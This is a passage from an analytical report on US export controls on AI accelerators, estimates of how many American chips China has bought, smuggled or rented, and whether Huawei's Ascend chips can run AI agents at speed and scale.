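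"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP in total, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That is about 758 H100s. The threshold applies to a single data centre or to a group of linked data centres that share resources and balance their work as one system.

Data centres that already provided this much computing to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. If they continue without one, they "face future export restrictions", which presumably means they could not buy more chips. Morrison Foerster thinks some of BIS's statements about whether earlier arrangements were legal are contestable, so a few operators may challenge the rule instead of applying.

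BIS exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose the posts or products that people see online, saying that they do not pose the same threat. But a social media company could use the same GPUs to run agents at night, and the data centre's owner may be unable to tell the difference.

### Five more countries, and an old rule repealed

The rule also adds a licence requirement for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on to China. Companies with US headquarters are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments. A US cloud provider can therefore keep expanding in Malaysia without a licence for each delivery, but a Malaysian competitor needs one. The US provider must still follow the limit on serving Chinese customers.

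BIS threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and further licence requirements. It also makes it harder for chip designers in certain countries to have advanced chips made abroad. Factories and packaging companies must presume that an advanced processor is a restricted data centre chip unless they can show otherwise, and BIS removes some of the ways they can show this. This targets designers that might order accelerators from a company such as TSMC while describing them as unrestricted chips.

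Finally, the rule repeals the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025, days before leaving office. That rule would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide, sorted countries into tiers and controlled the weights of some AI models. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, but left the text in the regulations for another 18 months. In May 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that the announcement counted as a rule and should have gone to Congress first. The repeal also removes the control on model weights.

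### How much computing fits under the threshold

Because BIS set the threshold in TPP, it restricts training much more than it restricts agents. The training run of 10²⁶ operations discussed earlier would take 29,000 H100s about 100 days, while a data centre with 758 H100s would need more than ten years.

The same data centre could run about 20,000 agents at 42 tokens per second. It would have 94 complete servers of eight H100s, and each server would have room for 217 agents with 16,000-token contexts. The data centre could easily run Vapor Panda's hacking campaign, which probably needed no more than a few dozen accelerators.

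At the same speed, 94 servers of H200s could run about 30,000 agents, 50% more than the other servers, because H200s have 43% more memory bandwidth and more room for contexts. Yet both types of server count equally toward the threshold.

| Chip | Chips needed to reach 12 million TPP | Their combined memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|
| B200 | 333 | 2,700 TB/s |
| H100 | 758 | 2,500 TB/s |
| H200 | 758 | 3,600 TB/s |
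| H20 | 5,068 | 20,300 TB/s |

The H20 row may understate the gap. Morrison Foerster describes the control as covering chips classified under 3A090 and computers under 4A090, and the H20 falls below the limits for 3A090. A data centre full of H20s, if one existed outside China, would therefore appear to be outside the remote access rule. The January rule's bandwidth test would have distinguished between these chips, but BIS did not use it here.

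The threshold also applies to each unlinked data centre separately. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider whether BIS might treat the sites as one, and whether to separate the computing that serves Chinese customers. A Chinese company could rent 700 H100s in each of ten unrelated data centres and run ten groups of agents. The separation would have little effect on the agents but would hinder a training run far more, as on the scattered clusters described earlier. If the sites had fast connections, they might count as linked.

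BIS may have set the threshold this high deliberately. It says it wants to undermine Chinese companies' ability to train advanced models, and a threshold low enough to stop every large group of agents would also affect a lot of ordinary cloud business. But BIS also says the rule prevents the running of advanced models that could support espionage and cyberattacks. The threshold does little to prevent that, because such operations need so few chips.

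### Bills in Congress

BIS can change its rules quickly. The January rule took effect the day it was published, without a public comment period, and a later rule could raise its limits to include the B200. Several members of Congress want to remove some of this discretion.

On 8 December 2026 a senior House Republican released the text of the annual defence bill, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), which includes three measures on chips. The House could vote on it within days, according to *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026). Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the measures have a much better chance of becoming law than they would as separate bills. None of them is law until both chambers pass the bill and the president signs it.

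The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B200, to China for 18 months. BIS already presumes that it will deny licences for these sales, so the ban would change little at first, but the administration could no longer lift the restriction by issuing a new rule. For other advanced chips, Congress would have 30 days to block a licence (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). The H200 would be an obvious candidate for this review, although Nvidia has stopped selling it under licence.

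The defence bill would also make the Commerce Department require licences for remote access to AI chips. The Remote Access Security Act, a separate bill that the House passed in January 2026, would extend export control law to remote access itself, so BIS would no longer have to regulate renting indirectly through chip shipments. The November rule makes both measures less urgent, but a future administration could repeal a rule more easily than a law.

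The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory checks for advanced chips sold abroad. Nvidia announced a narrower requirement of its own on 30 November, under which foreign companies that specialise in renting out its chips must install software that can track the chips for US audits.

The MATCH Act would restrict sales to China of chipmaking equipment from ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron, and give allied governments 150 days to adopt matching controls. An earlier version would have banned ASML from servicing restricted machines that Chinese factories already own, but negotiators softened the bill to allow servicing with US permission. Chris McGuire, who worked on the National Security Council under President Biden, told Shepardson and Freifeld that the weaker version would still stop exports of several critical tools that China can buy today.

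## How does China obtain American accelerators, and how many?

Chinese companies buy US-designed accelerators legally, smuggle them in, or rent them in other countries. Together, these routes have probably given them the equivalent of about 2.2 million H100s. The legal purchases are fairly easy to count from company accounts, but the estimates of smuggled and rented chips could each be wrong by a factor of two or more.

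Researchers usually add up different chips by converting them to H100-equivalents. They divide a chip's peak 8-bit arithmetic speed by that of an H100, so a B200 counts as about 2.3 and an H20 as 0.15. The unit leaves out memory, so it is a poor guide to how well a chip runs agents. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, which tries to count every accelerator that Chinese companies can use, adopts the unit for lack of a better one but says the H20 is arguably more powerful than the H100 for running AI models.

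### Legal purchases up to 2025

ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, estimates China's legal purchases at about 460,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 395,000 to 570,000. The estimate relies on sales data that Epoch AI compiled.

| Chip | Main years of sale | Number sold to China | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 2020–2022 | 198,000 | 62,000 |
| A800 | 2022–2023 | 121,000 | 38,000 |
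| H800 | 2022–2023 | 116,000 | 116,000 |
| H20 | 2024–2025 | 1,495,000 | 224,000 |
| AMD MI308X | 2024–2025 | 32,500 | 22,000 |

Most of the uncertainty comes from the A100, because Nvidia sold it worldwide and researchers have to guess how many went to China. Nvidia made the A800, H800 and H20 for the Chinese market, so its accounts give a better idea of those sales.

The H20s cost China almost $18 billion, or about $12,000 each, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). They provide about half of the arithmetic capacity China bought legally, but a far larger share of the memory bandwidth. At 4 terabytes per second each, they can together read data as fast as 1.8 million H100s, eight times the number that would match their arithmetic capacity. For running agents, the H20 was therefore by far the most important chip China bought.

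H20 sales stopped in April 2025, when the US government began requiring a licence. The US relented in July, but the Chinese government then restricted H20 imports, and sales did not resume.

### The H200 in 2026

The H200 met the same obstacle. After BIS began to review applications case by case in January 2026, it approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and TikTok's owner, ByteDance. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026) reports a limit of 75,000 chips per customer, while *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports a limit of 100,000. Together, the ten companies could have bought at most 750,000 chips under the lower limit, or one million under the higher.

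Few chips shipped at first. On 14 July Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told Congress there had been "minimal exports" (AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026)). According to Quaggin's *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (2026), he was counting Hong Kong as well as the mainland.

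The first sizeable deliveries came in the following weeks. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026) reported on 19 August that ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s. The Chinese government was issuing its own import licences case by case, and James reports that each company had to keep most of its allowance outside the mainland.

On 6 November Reuters, citing two people familiar with the matter, reported that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports (AsiaOne, *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, 2026). Several large internet companies had by then obtained about 10,000 each. Grunewald (2026), in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimates that about 40,000 had entered the mainland in total.

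Hong Kong can't easily use the rest because it lacks the power to run them, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*. An H200 draws up to 700 watts, so 600,000 would need up to 420 megawatts, not counting cooling or the servers' other components.

Nvidia said on 17 November that it had stopped shipping licensed chips to China. Colette Kress, then its interim chief executive, told investors that the company had sold $2.4 billion of them in the quarter to 25 October and had no current plans to ship more. She did not explain why or say whether the halt was permanent, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Nvidia's forecast for the following quarter includes no sales of these chips, and by early December there was no public sign that shipments had resumed.

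The $2.4 billion is hard to reconcile with a stockpile of 600,000. If Kessler was right in July, nearly all of those chips arrived after the middle of that month, and Nvidia should have recorded most of the sales in the quarter to October. But $2.4 billion for 600,000 chips is only about $4,000 each, a third of the price of the much weaker H20. At an assumed price of $30,000 each, $2.4 billion would buy 80,000 chips. Either the stockpile is much smaller than Reuters' sources believed, or Nvidia had not yet recorded most of the sales.

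### Beijing's reasons and Washington's share

The Chinese government wants its companies to depend less on US technology. In July the technology publication The Information reported that officials had told Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and others that they could buy limited numbers of H200s for training. Officials might approve fewer than 200,000 in total. They wanted the companies to use Chinese processors first for inference.

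This division makes sense as industrial policy, because training depends more heavily on Nvidia's software, while inference is a large market where Chinese chips can more easily replace Nvidia's. But it keeps the H200 out of inference, which would benefit most from its memory. By the earlier estimate of 160,000 H200s per million agents, 600,000 H200s could run almost four million agents with long histories at moderate speed.

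The shortage has raised prices in China. At the end of October, mainland sellers were asking more than 6 million yuan (roughly $900,000) for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. A server with Blackwell chips, which the United States still bans from sale to China, cost more than 20 million yuan.

Some buyers have turned to weaker chips. Reuters reported in October that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than three million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, worth more than $35 billion at list price, which comply with US rules. That is twice the number of H20s China ever bought. The orders may not all be filled, however, and Beijing could block these cards too.

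The US government takes its 25% share of H200 sales as a tariff when the chips enter the United States for testing. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which is probably why the government doesn't collect its share when the chips leave. If the tariff applied to the full sale price, the $2.4 billion of sales would have raised $600 million.

### A smuggling estimate based on power and trade

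The largest recent estimate of smuggling comes from SemiAnalysis. *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* (Patel, Doug and colleagues, 2026) states that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China, not counting models that Nvidia designed to comply with US rules. The figure comes from a commercial database that tracks where chips are made and where they go.

The number of chips that 1.5 gigawatts could power depends on the chip model. At the earlier figure of 550,000 GPUs per gigawatt for NVL72 racks, it would power about 830,000 Blackwell GPUs, or 1.9 million H100-equivalents. If the chips were all H100s in ordinary eight-GPU servers, which draw about 10 kilowatts each, it would power 1.2 million. The Tom's Hardware article *Mass smuggling of up to 1.5 million Nvidia AI GPUs* gives a higher number of chips in its headline, apparently by assuming one kilowatt per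 chip.

*No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) supports the estimate with public trade statistics. Taiwan records where it ships a server and China records where the server was made, so a server that goes from Taiwan to Malaysia and then to China appears as a Taiwanese export to Malaysia and a Chinese import from Taiwan. The value of servers that China reports importing from Taiwan is 75 times the value that Taiwan reports exporting to China.

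The gap shows that a lot of equipment reaches China through other countries, but much of that trade may be legal. The customs category includes ordinary servers, which need no licence, and Nanos and colleagues acknowledge that the gap is not all AI chips. Any two countries' customs figures for the same trade also tend to differ.

They address this problem by dividing the value of the Malaysian and Indonesian shipments by the number of units, which gives an average price of $350,000 to $450,000. That is far too high for ordinary servers, but matches the $300,000 to $600,000 that Ali and colleagues give for a server with eight recent GPUs. The average rose steeply in 2026 and is now higher than for servers shipped to the United States. A server with eight H20s would contain only about $100,000 worth of accelerators, so legal chips probably don't explain the price either.

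The price is good evidence that smugglers moved AI servers through Southeast Asia in 2026, but it doesn't confirm the total of 1.5 gigawatts. Nanos and colleagues put the value visible in trade statistics at no less than about $11 billion for the year. At $400,000 per server, that is 27,500 servers, or 220,000 chips if each server holds eight. Those chips would draw 0.3 to 0.4 gigawatts, about a quarter of the total at most. The rest depends on earlier years and on the firm's private data, which outsiders can't check. SemiAnalysis believes the largest source is chips re-exported from the United States.

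*Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (Juniewicz, Epoch AI) makes a similar comparison for earlier years and finds a smaller flow. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. At the same price per server, the difference of about $3 billion would pay for 64,000 chips. This comparison covers only one route, and, as with the previous one, some of the difference may be ordinary servers.

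### Estimates built from known cases

*Diversion and resale*, also from Epoch AI, estimates that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The estimate blends two calculations.

One Epoch AI estimate of smuggling starts with the chips that prosecutors or journalists say went missing on their way to legitimate buyers, about 157,000 chips or 282,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI lowers the number because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China. It then raises the number by assuming that investigators detect only about a quarter of smuggling, a rate based partly on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud. The result is about 530,000.

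The other calculation is based on sellers inside China, where trading in restricted chips is legal. It uses press interviews to multiply the number of dealers by the number of chips each one sells, then adds an allowance for buyers who don't use dealers. This gives about 700,000.

The estimate of total smuggling depends most on the detection rate. The true total would be little larger than the known cases if investigators had found 80% of the smuggling, but several times larger if they had found 10%. Nobody knows which rate is closer to the truth.

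Other published estimates in the table give similar totals, but they are not independent. CNAS (2025) extrapolated from known cases to estimate smuggling in 2024. ChinaTalk used that result for 2024 and added its own simulation for 2025. Epoch AI used the CNAS method for its count of dealers.

| Estimate | Period | Central figure | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 10,000 to several hundred thousand |
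| ChinaTalk | Through 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | Through 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000–1.6 million |
| SemiAnalysis | Through November 2026 | over 1.5 gigawatts | about 1.2–1.9 million H100-equivalents, depending on the model |

SemiAnalysis's figure is two to three times Epoch AI's central estimate, but it covers most of another year. If both were right, smugglers would have moved between 0.5 and 1.2 million H100-equivalents in 2026. The lower end of that range is easier to believe, because the $11 billion of suspicious trade would account for 220,000 H100-equivalents if the chips were H100s and 500,000 if they were B200s.

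### Cases in court and missing chips

Two cases account for almost 90% of Epoch AI's list. In the larger one, US prosecutors accuse several people who worked for the server maker Supermicro, including a co-founder, of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers through a front company. Epoch AI estimates that these servers contained about 80,000 chips. The indictment says explicitly that $510 million worth of the servers reached China within a few weeks in April and May 2025, and suggests that most of the rest also ended up there.

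Grunewald reports that a Bangkok company called OBON received the servers. The servers would have needed more than 100 megawatts of data centre capacity, and all of Thailand has only a few hundred, so OBON probably could not have used them itself. The charges are still unproven.

The other large case is Megaspeed, a Singapore company that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025. Nvidia checked Megaspeed's sites in late 2025 and found about 86,000 of them. Epoch AI lists the other 50,000 as possibly smuggled. Most of those were B200s, so they account for 111,000 of Epoch's total of 282,000 H100-equivalents. Nvidia has since said that it found "substantially" all of the remaining chips in other warehouses. But two of the eight data centre operators that Nvidia said it had visited told reporters they did not have Megaspeed's servers. Megaspeed denies smuggling.

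Counting servers in person may not reveal whether any have been smuggled. Gregory Allen told a House committee in 2025 that smugglers had copied the serial numbers of servers already in China and attached them to other machines before an inspection. He also cited interviews with members of eight smuggling networks that had each completed a deal worth more than $100 million.

Removing Megaspeed would shrink Epoch AI's list by about 40%, but newer allegations could more than offset that. Two people told The Information that a former Megaspeed executive helped arrange shipments of about 240,000 banned chips into China through Chinese companies. That is more chips than Epoch AI's entire list contains, though some may already be on it. C4ADS (2026), a research group that studies illicit trade, found further cases in six months of government records and says its findings almost certainly understate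 the problem.

Customs officers stop only a small part of the trade. In June Malaysia seized 72 servers, worth S$16.7 million, that exporters had declared as computer components (The Straits Times, *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport*, 2026). In October it intercepted another shipment, worth US$12.2 million (Fortune, *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips*, 2026). Together the two seizures were worth about US$25 million, less than 1% of the gap that Juniewicz found in the Malaysian trade figures.

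Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang told the Senate banking committee on 3 December 2026, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He had said in 2025 that he saw no evidence of smuggling, and NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) describes this answer as his first acknowledgement of it. In his written evidence, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he says he believes Nvidia sold no restricted chips to customers it thought were diverting them. He gives no estimate there of how many chips reached China.

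Smuggled chips can end up with well-known developers. According to Chinese financing documents that Grunewald cites, Moonshot AI, the company behind the Kimi models, rents banned Nvidia servers inside China. The servers' owner, a drone distributor, had bought them from a company owned by an online liquor seller. Moonshot disputes the documents. Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (2026) reports that researchers found signs of Blackwell chips in Chinese models, but companies could have used those chips legally abroad.

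### Who rents chips abroad, and how many

Chinese companies have had little need to smuggle chips that they could rent. Megaspeed rented Nvidia servers in Southeast Asia to Alibaba and others. In December 2025 Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s, according to Carnegie Endowment (2026). That is $80,000 per chip, slightly more than it would cost to buy the chip and its share of a server, so the contract presumably runs for several years. Chinese customers in Southeast Asia have reserved capacity for terms of five to seven years.

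ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies rent about a million H100-equivalents abroad (range 600,000 to 1.8 million). To get this estimate, it assigned a range of sizes to each known or reported project, added an allowance for unknown ones, and ran a simulation. The largest source of uncertainty is a cluster for ByteDance and the US company Oracle in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore. ChinaTalk asked the four largest US cloud providers what share of their capacity serves Chinese companies, and none would say.

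King instead gives a range for how many chips Chinese companies have rented. Her lower bound of 670,000 comes from reported deals. For the upper bound, she starts with the 20 million H100-equivalents that the main chip designers sold from 2022 to 2025 and subtracts chips in China, chips owned by companies that don't rent them out, and capacity that US AI developers use. This leaves about 9 million, the most that Chinese companies could conceivably have rented. King thinks the true number is probably close to the lower bound.

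### Why distance matters little to agents

Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres per second. Johor is roughly 4,500 kilometres from Beijing, so a signal needs at least 45 milliseconds to go there and back. Cables don't run straight and network equipment adds delay, so 80 milliseconds is a reasonable assumption for the round trip.

An agent incurs this delay once per step rather than once per token, because the chips in Johor can generate a whole step without input from Beijing. The median coding step takes about 4.6 seconds to generate, and one round trip adds less than 2% to that.

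As with the satellite links described earlier, the delay occurs at every step only if the tools are far from the model. The table applies the 80 milliseconds to the same 50-step task.

| Arrangement | At 48 tokens per second | At 1,000 tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| Model and user in the same place | 725 s | 130 s |
| Model and tools in Johor, user in Beijing | 725.1 s | 130.1 s |
| Model in Johor, tools in Beijing | 729 s | 134 s |

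Even in the worst case, the fast agent takes only 3% longer. A history of 119,000 tokens is about half a megabyte of text, which a 100-megabit-per-second connection can send in 0.04 seconds.

Distance would matter if an operator split one model between two countries. Davies and colleagues assumed 240 exchanges between chips for every token. If each exchange had to cross from Johor to Beijing, which takes about 40 milliseconds, one token would take almost 10 seconds. Each copy of a model therefore has to stay within one data centre, but its users can be almost anywhere.

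The Carnegie Endowment reports that Alibaba and ByteDance already train models in Southeast Asia. ChinaTalk suggests that latency probably prevents Chinese companies from using rented chips for large-scale training, but this seems wrong if the data and the chips are in the same place. A reader commenting on ChinaTalk's article argues that Chinese restrictions on sending user data abroad are a bigger obstacle. Moving the data can also be difficult. In March 2025, Chinese engineers reportedly flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of data, planning to take the finished models home (Fortune (2025)).

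### What has changed since November

The remote access rule made new rentals of this size much harder to arrange. BIS's threshold is equivalent to 333 B200s, and Tencent's Japanese contract covers 45 times as many. Existing customers may keep their chips for now, because data centres have until 17 February 2027 to obtain licences.

Suppliers reacted before that deadline. Nanos and colleagues relay reports that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop sending AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, and that Dell and Supermicro told customers there that they could not deliver servers they had already ordered. Some data centre owners with Chinese tenants are reportedly trying to sell their chips, and banks have suspended loans for related projects.

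AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a summary of SemiAnalysis's findings, reports that customers or suppliers have delayed or cancelled $12.58 billion of cloud business since the rule. At the price Tencent paid, that sum would rent about 157,000 B200s, or 360,000 H100-equivalents. This is a third of ChinaTalk's estimate for all Chinese rentals, though contract lengths differ and delayed deals may still go ahead. SemiAnalysis also expects that Chinese developers may train more of their models at home and run them abroad, which would fit within a threshold that allows many small groups of agents.

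### The routes in common units

The table below uses Epoch AI's estimate for smuggling and ChinaTalk's for legal purchases and rentals. It counts an H200 as one H100, since they have the same arithmetic performance, and includes only the H200s that have entered the mainland. The number of these H200s ranges from the 20,000 reported in August to the 80,000 that Nvidia's licensed revenue might represent. The last column compares the chips with H100s by memory bandwidth instead of arithmetic performance. It assumes that the smuggled and rented chips are mostly H100s, H200s and B200s, which have similar ratios of arithmetic performance to bandwidth.

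| Route | H100-equivalents by arithmetic | Range | By memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases through 2025 | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | 2.1 million |
| Licensed H200s in 2026 | 40,000 | 20,000–80,000 | 60,000 |
| Smuggling through 2025 | 660,000 | 290,000–1.6 million | 650,000 |
| Rented abroad | 1.0 million | 600,000–1.8 million | 1.0 million |
| Total | 2.2 million | 1.3–4.1 million | 3.8 million |

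The range for the total adds the low ends of the other ranges together and does the same for the high ends, so the true number is unlikely to be near either extreme. Megaspeed is the main risk of double counting. If its 50,000 missing chips are in Southeast Asian warehouses, they should be counted as rented rather than smuggled.

The total leaves out chips smuggled in 2026, the H200s in Hong Kong and the RTX Pro cards on order, any of which could raise it considerably. As a rough check, the purchased and smuggled chips, plus about 900,000 H100-equivalents that Chinese companies made themselves, come to about 10% of the 20 million sold worldwide. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives the same share, based on customs records.

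Renting gives China more arithmetic capacity than any other route, but the chips it bought legally give it the most memory bandwidth because of the H20.

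## Can Chinese-made chips run agents at speed and scale?

Chinese-made chips can already run agents at ordinary speeds. Huawei's best current chip reads memory slightly faster than Nvidia's H100, and DeepSeek reports serving live users on it at 138 tokens per second. The bigger problem is making enough chips. Huawei's 2026 output will probably provide less than 4% of the arithmetic capacity of Nvidia's, mainly because China makes so little high-bandwidth memory.

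### Speed for a single agent

Huawei sells two versions of its Ascend 950, with the same processor but different memory. The 950PR is meant for prefill and the 950DT for decode and training. Many data centres still use the older 910C. The table shows results for the test from earlier sections, a single agent running a model with 70 gigabytes of weights, based on specifications from Epoch AI and Nvidia.

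| Chip | Memory | Bandwidth | Maximum tokens per second, 70 GB model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 128 GB | 1.6 TB/s | 23 |
| Ascend 910C | 128 GB | 3.2 TB/s | 46 |
| Ascend 950DT | 144 GB | 4 TB/s | 57 |
| Nvidia H200 | 141 GB | 4.8 TB/s | 69 |
| Nvidia B200 | 192 GB | 8 TB/s | 114 |
| Nvidia Rubin | 288 GB | 20–22 TB/s | 286–314 |

The 950DT matches the H20's speed and reaches about four-fifths of the H200's, but only half of the B200's and less than a fifth of Rubin's.

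The 950 is further behind in arithmetic speed. Both versions perform about 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second, half as many as the H100 and fewer than the 910C's 1,500 trillion. This hardly matters when the chip runs only one agent. On the median coding step that Zhu and colleagues recorded, the 950DT would need at least 3.9 seconds with the 70-gigabyte model, compared with 4.5 for the H100 and 3.2 for the H200.

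Shan and Patel (2026) report in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* that only a fraction of Huawei's processors and memory stacks meet their target specifications. Huawei therefore sorts both into grades and pairs weaker memory with weaker processors.

Cambricon, Biren, Baidu and Alibaba also design accelerators. According to TrendForce, Cambricon's chips could run DeepSeek's V4 model the day it was released. The Hangzhou government's *DeepSeek unveils AI model for domestic chips in symbolic break from Nvidia* (2026) describes software that adapted the smaller V4-Flash to several more domestic chips. This shows that the chips can run current models, but not how fast they run them.

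### Linking hundreds of weaker chips

Huawei makes up for weaker chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix384 system links 384 910C chips across 16 racks. The system has 49 terabytes of memory, nearly four times as much as Nvidia's 72-GPU GB200 rack, and about twice that rack's memory bandwidth.

This suits mixture-of-experts models. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (Zuo, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes spreading DeepSeek-R1 over 320 processor dies (each 910C has two), so that each die held a single expert per layer. Each die then reads few weights, and each read serves many users' tokens. With contexts of about 4,000 tokens, each chip produced 1,943 tokens per second when every user got at least 20 per second, and 538 when every user got at least 67. By these figures, one chip can serve about 97 agents at the slower speed but only eight at the faster one.

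The first drawback is power use. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* puts the draw of 42 such systems at about 23 megawatts, or about 550 kilowatts each. Nvidia's rack draws 120 to 140 kilowatts.

Communication between chips also slows agents down. In *Huawei Cloud Model-as-a-Service on the CloudMatrix384 SuperPod* (2025), Huawei's engineers found that sending tokens to experts and collecting the results took at least a quarter of the time spent on the expert layers. They also measured transfers between two chips at under 20 microseconds for anything smaller than a megabyte. Davies and colleagues assumed 1.5 microseconds per exchange for their ideal system. Eight 950DTs could in theory run the 70-gigabyte model at 457 tokens per second, but if each of the 240 exchanges per token took 10 microseconds, the delays would add 2.4 milliseconds to the 2.2 milliseconds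 spent reading from memory, and the speed would fall to about 220 tokens per second.

Larger systems are also less reliable because they have more parts that can fail. CloudMatrix384 uses 6,912 optical modules, according to Forrester's *Huawei Just Raised The Stakes*. If each module failed on average once in 100 years, a rate chosen only for illustration, the system would lose one about every five days. Huawei's engineers at first restarted the whole cluster after a fault, but later wrote software that detects stalled transfers, replaces individual components and recomputes only the lost tokens.

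Huawei's next system, due in late 2026, connects 8,192 chips from its 950 series. At that size it can't give every pair of chips a full-speed connection, so traffic between distant chips passes through several shared links. Epoch AI notes that Huawei hasn't published measurements that would show how much this slows the system. An operator can avoid most of the problem by keeping each copy of a model on neighbouring chips, which is easier for agents than for a large training run.

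### What DeepSeek's software recovers

DeepSeek designed its V4 models partly around Huawei's hardware. V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses 49 billion per token, and V4-Flash has 284 billion but uses 13 billion, according to AESOP Academy (2026). At one byte per parameter, a chip running V4-Flash reads 13 gigabytes for each token, less than a fifth of what the 70-gigabyte model requires.

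V4 also compresses the KV cache. Some layers merge the keys and values of 128 tokens into one entry. Others merge only four tokens, then use a small search step to pick which entries to read. *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time* (Shan, Quilici and Chen, 2026) reports a 50-fold reduction in the cache at a million tokens. AESOP Academy gives a tenfold reduction, but relative to DeepSeek's previous model, V3.2, which already had a compact cache. Either way, the smaller cache reduces the need for memory, the part of the chip that Huawei finds hardest to supply.

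On 1 December 2026 DeepSeek published the software it uses to serve V4.1 Flash on Ascend chips, along with figures from its live service. 凤凰网's *DeepSeek开源昇腾推理代码* (2026) reports 137.9 tokens per second for a single stream on the 950DT and a median wait of 277 milliseconds for the first token. The average request had 98,440 input tokens, 97.2% of them from the cache. Both figures are close to those for the coding sessions that Zhu and colleagues recorded, so much of this traffic probably comes from agents.

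At this speed, the 50-step task from earlier sections would take about five and a half minutes, including the waits for first tokens, compared with 12 minutes at 48 tokens per second.

The table sets this result beside earlier ones. The A3 cards in the documentation of SGLang, an open-source serving program, contain the 910C.

| Model | Hardware | Input tokens | Tokens per second for one user |
|---|---|---|---|
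| DeepSeek-R1 | CloudMatrix384 | about 4,000 | 20–67 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 32 A3 cards | 128,000 | 9–38 |
| V4-Flash | 8 or 16 A3 cards | 8,000 | 20 |
| V4.1 Flash | Ascend 950DT | 98,000 (average) | 138 |

The lower figures partly reflect operators' choices. Huawei usually targeted 35 milliseconds per token, or 29 tokens per second, on its own cloud so that each chip could serve more users. Operators of Nvidia chips make similar choices. vLLM's *From Day 0 to Production SLAs* (2026) describes a service that ran a different Chinese model on 24 B300s with a target of 20 milliseconds per token, or 50 tokens per second.

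DeepSeek's figures cover only two hours on one day, according to Faisal (2026), in *DeepSeek Open-Sources Production Inference Code for Huawei's Ascend 950*, and DeepSeek has an interest in the success of domestic chips. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) covers the same release. DeepSeek refers to large-scale user traffic but doesn't say what share runs on Huawei chips, and it may still serve many users on Nvidia chips. Other companies that have the hardware can use the published code to check the speeds.

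Opinions differ on whether Huawei's software is good enough for everyone else. Epoch AI considers CANN, Huawei's counterpart to Nvidia's CUDA, years behind. DeepSeek once tried to train a model on Ascend chips and had to go back to Nvidia even after Huawei sent engineers to help. Shan and Patel call the Huawei ecosystem mature and expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on it by 2027 or 2028. The release of DeepSeek's V4 supports their view for inference. Shan and colleagues found that only Nvidia's and Huawei's software supported the model properly on the first day, while AMD's needed weeks of repairs. But DeepSeek's engineers did much of the work on Huawei's side, and a smaller developer with an unusual model couldn't count on that help.

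### What the service costs

DeepSeek's low prices are weak evidence about Huawei's chips, because DeepSeek's models are cheap to run on any hardware. In April, DeepSeek charged $0.28 per million output tokens for V4-Flash and $3.48 for V4-Pro, compared with $25 to $30 for leading US models, and it expected to cut V4-Pro's price as Huawei made more 950 chips (Fortune (2026)).

DeepSeek calculates that each Ascend card brings in 117.9 yuan (about $18) an hour at off-peak prices. At the $20,000 price Epoch AI assumes for a 950DT, a card that was always busy would earn back its price in less than two months, before the cost of the rest of the server, the building, electricity and staff. Cards are idle some of the time, but the margin is large enough that a mediocre chip can still be profitable.

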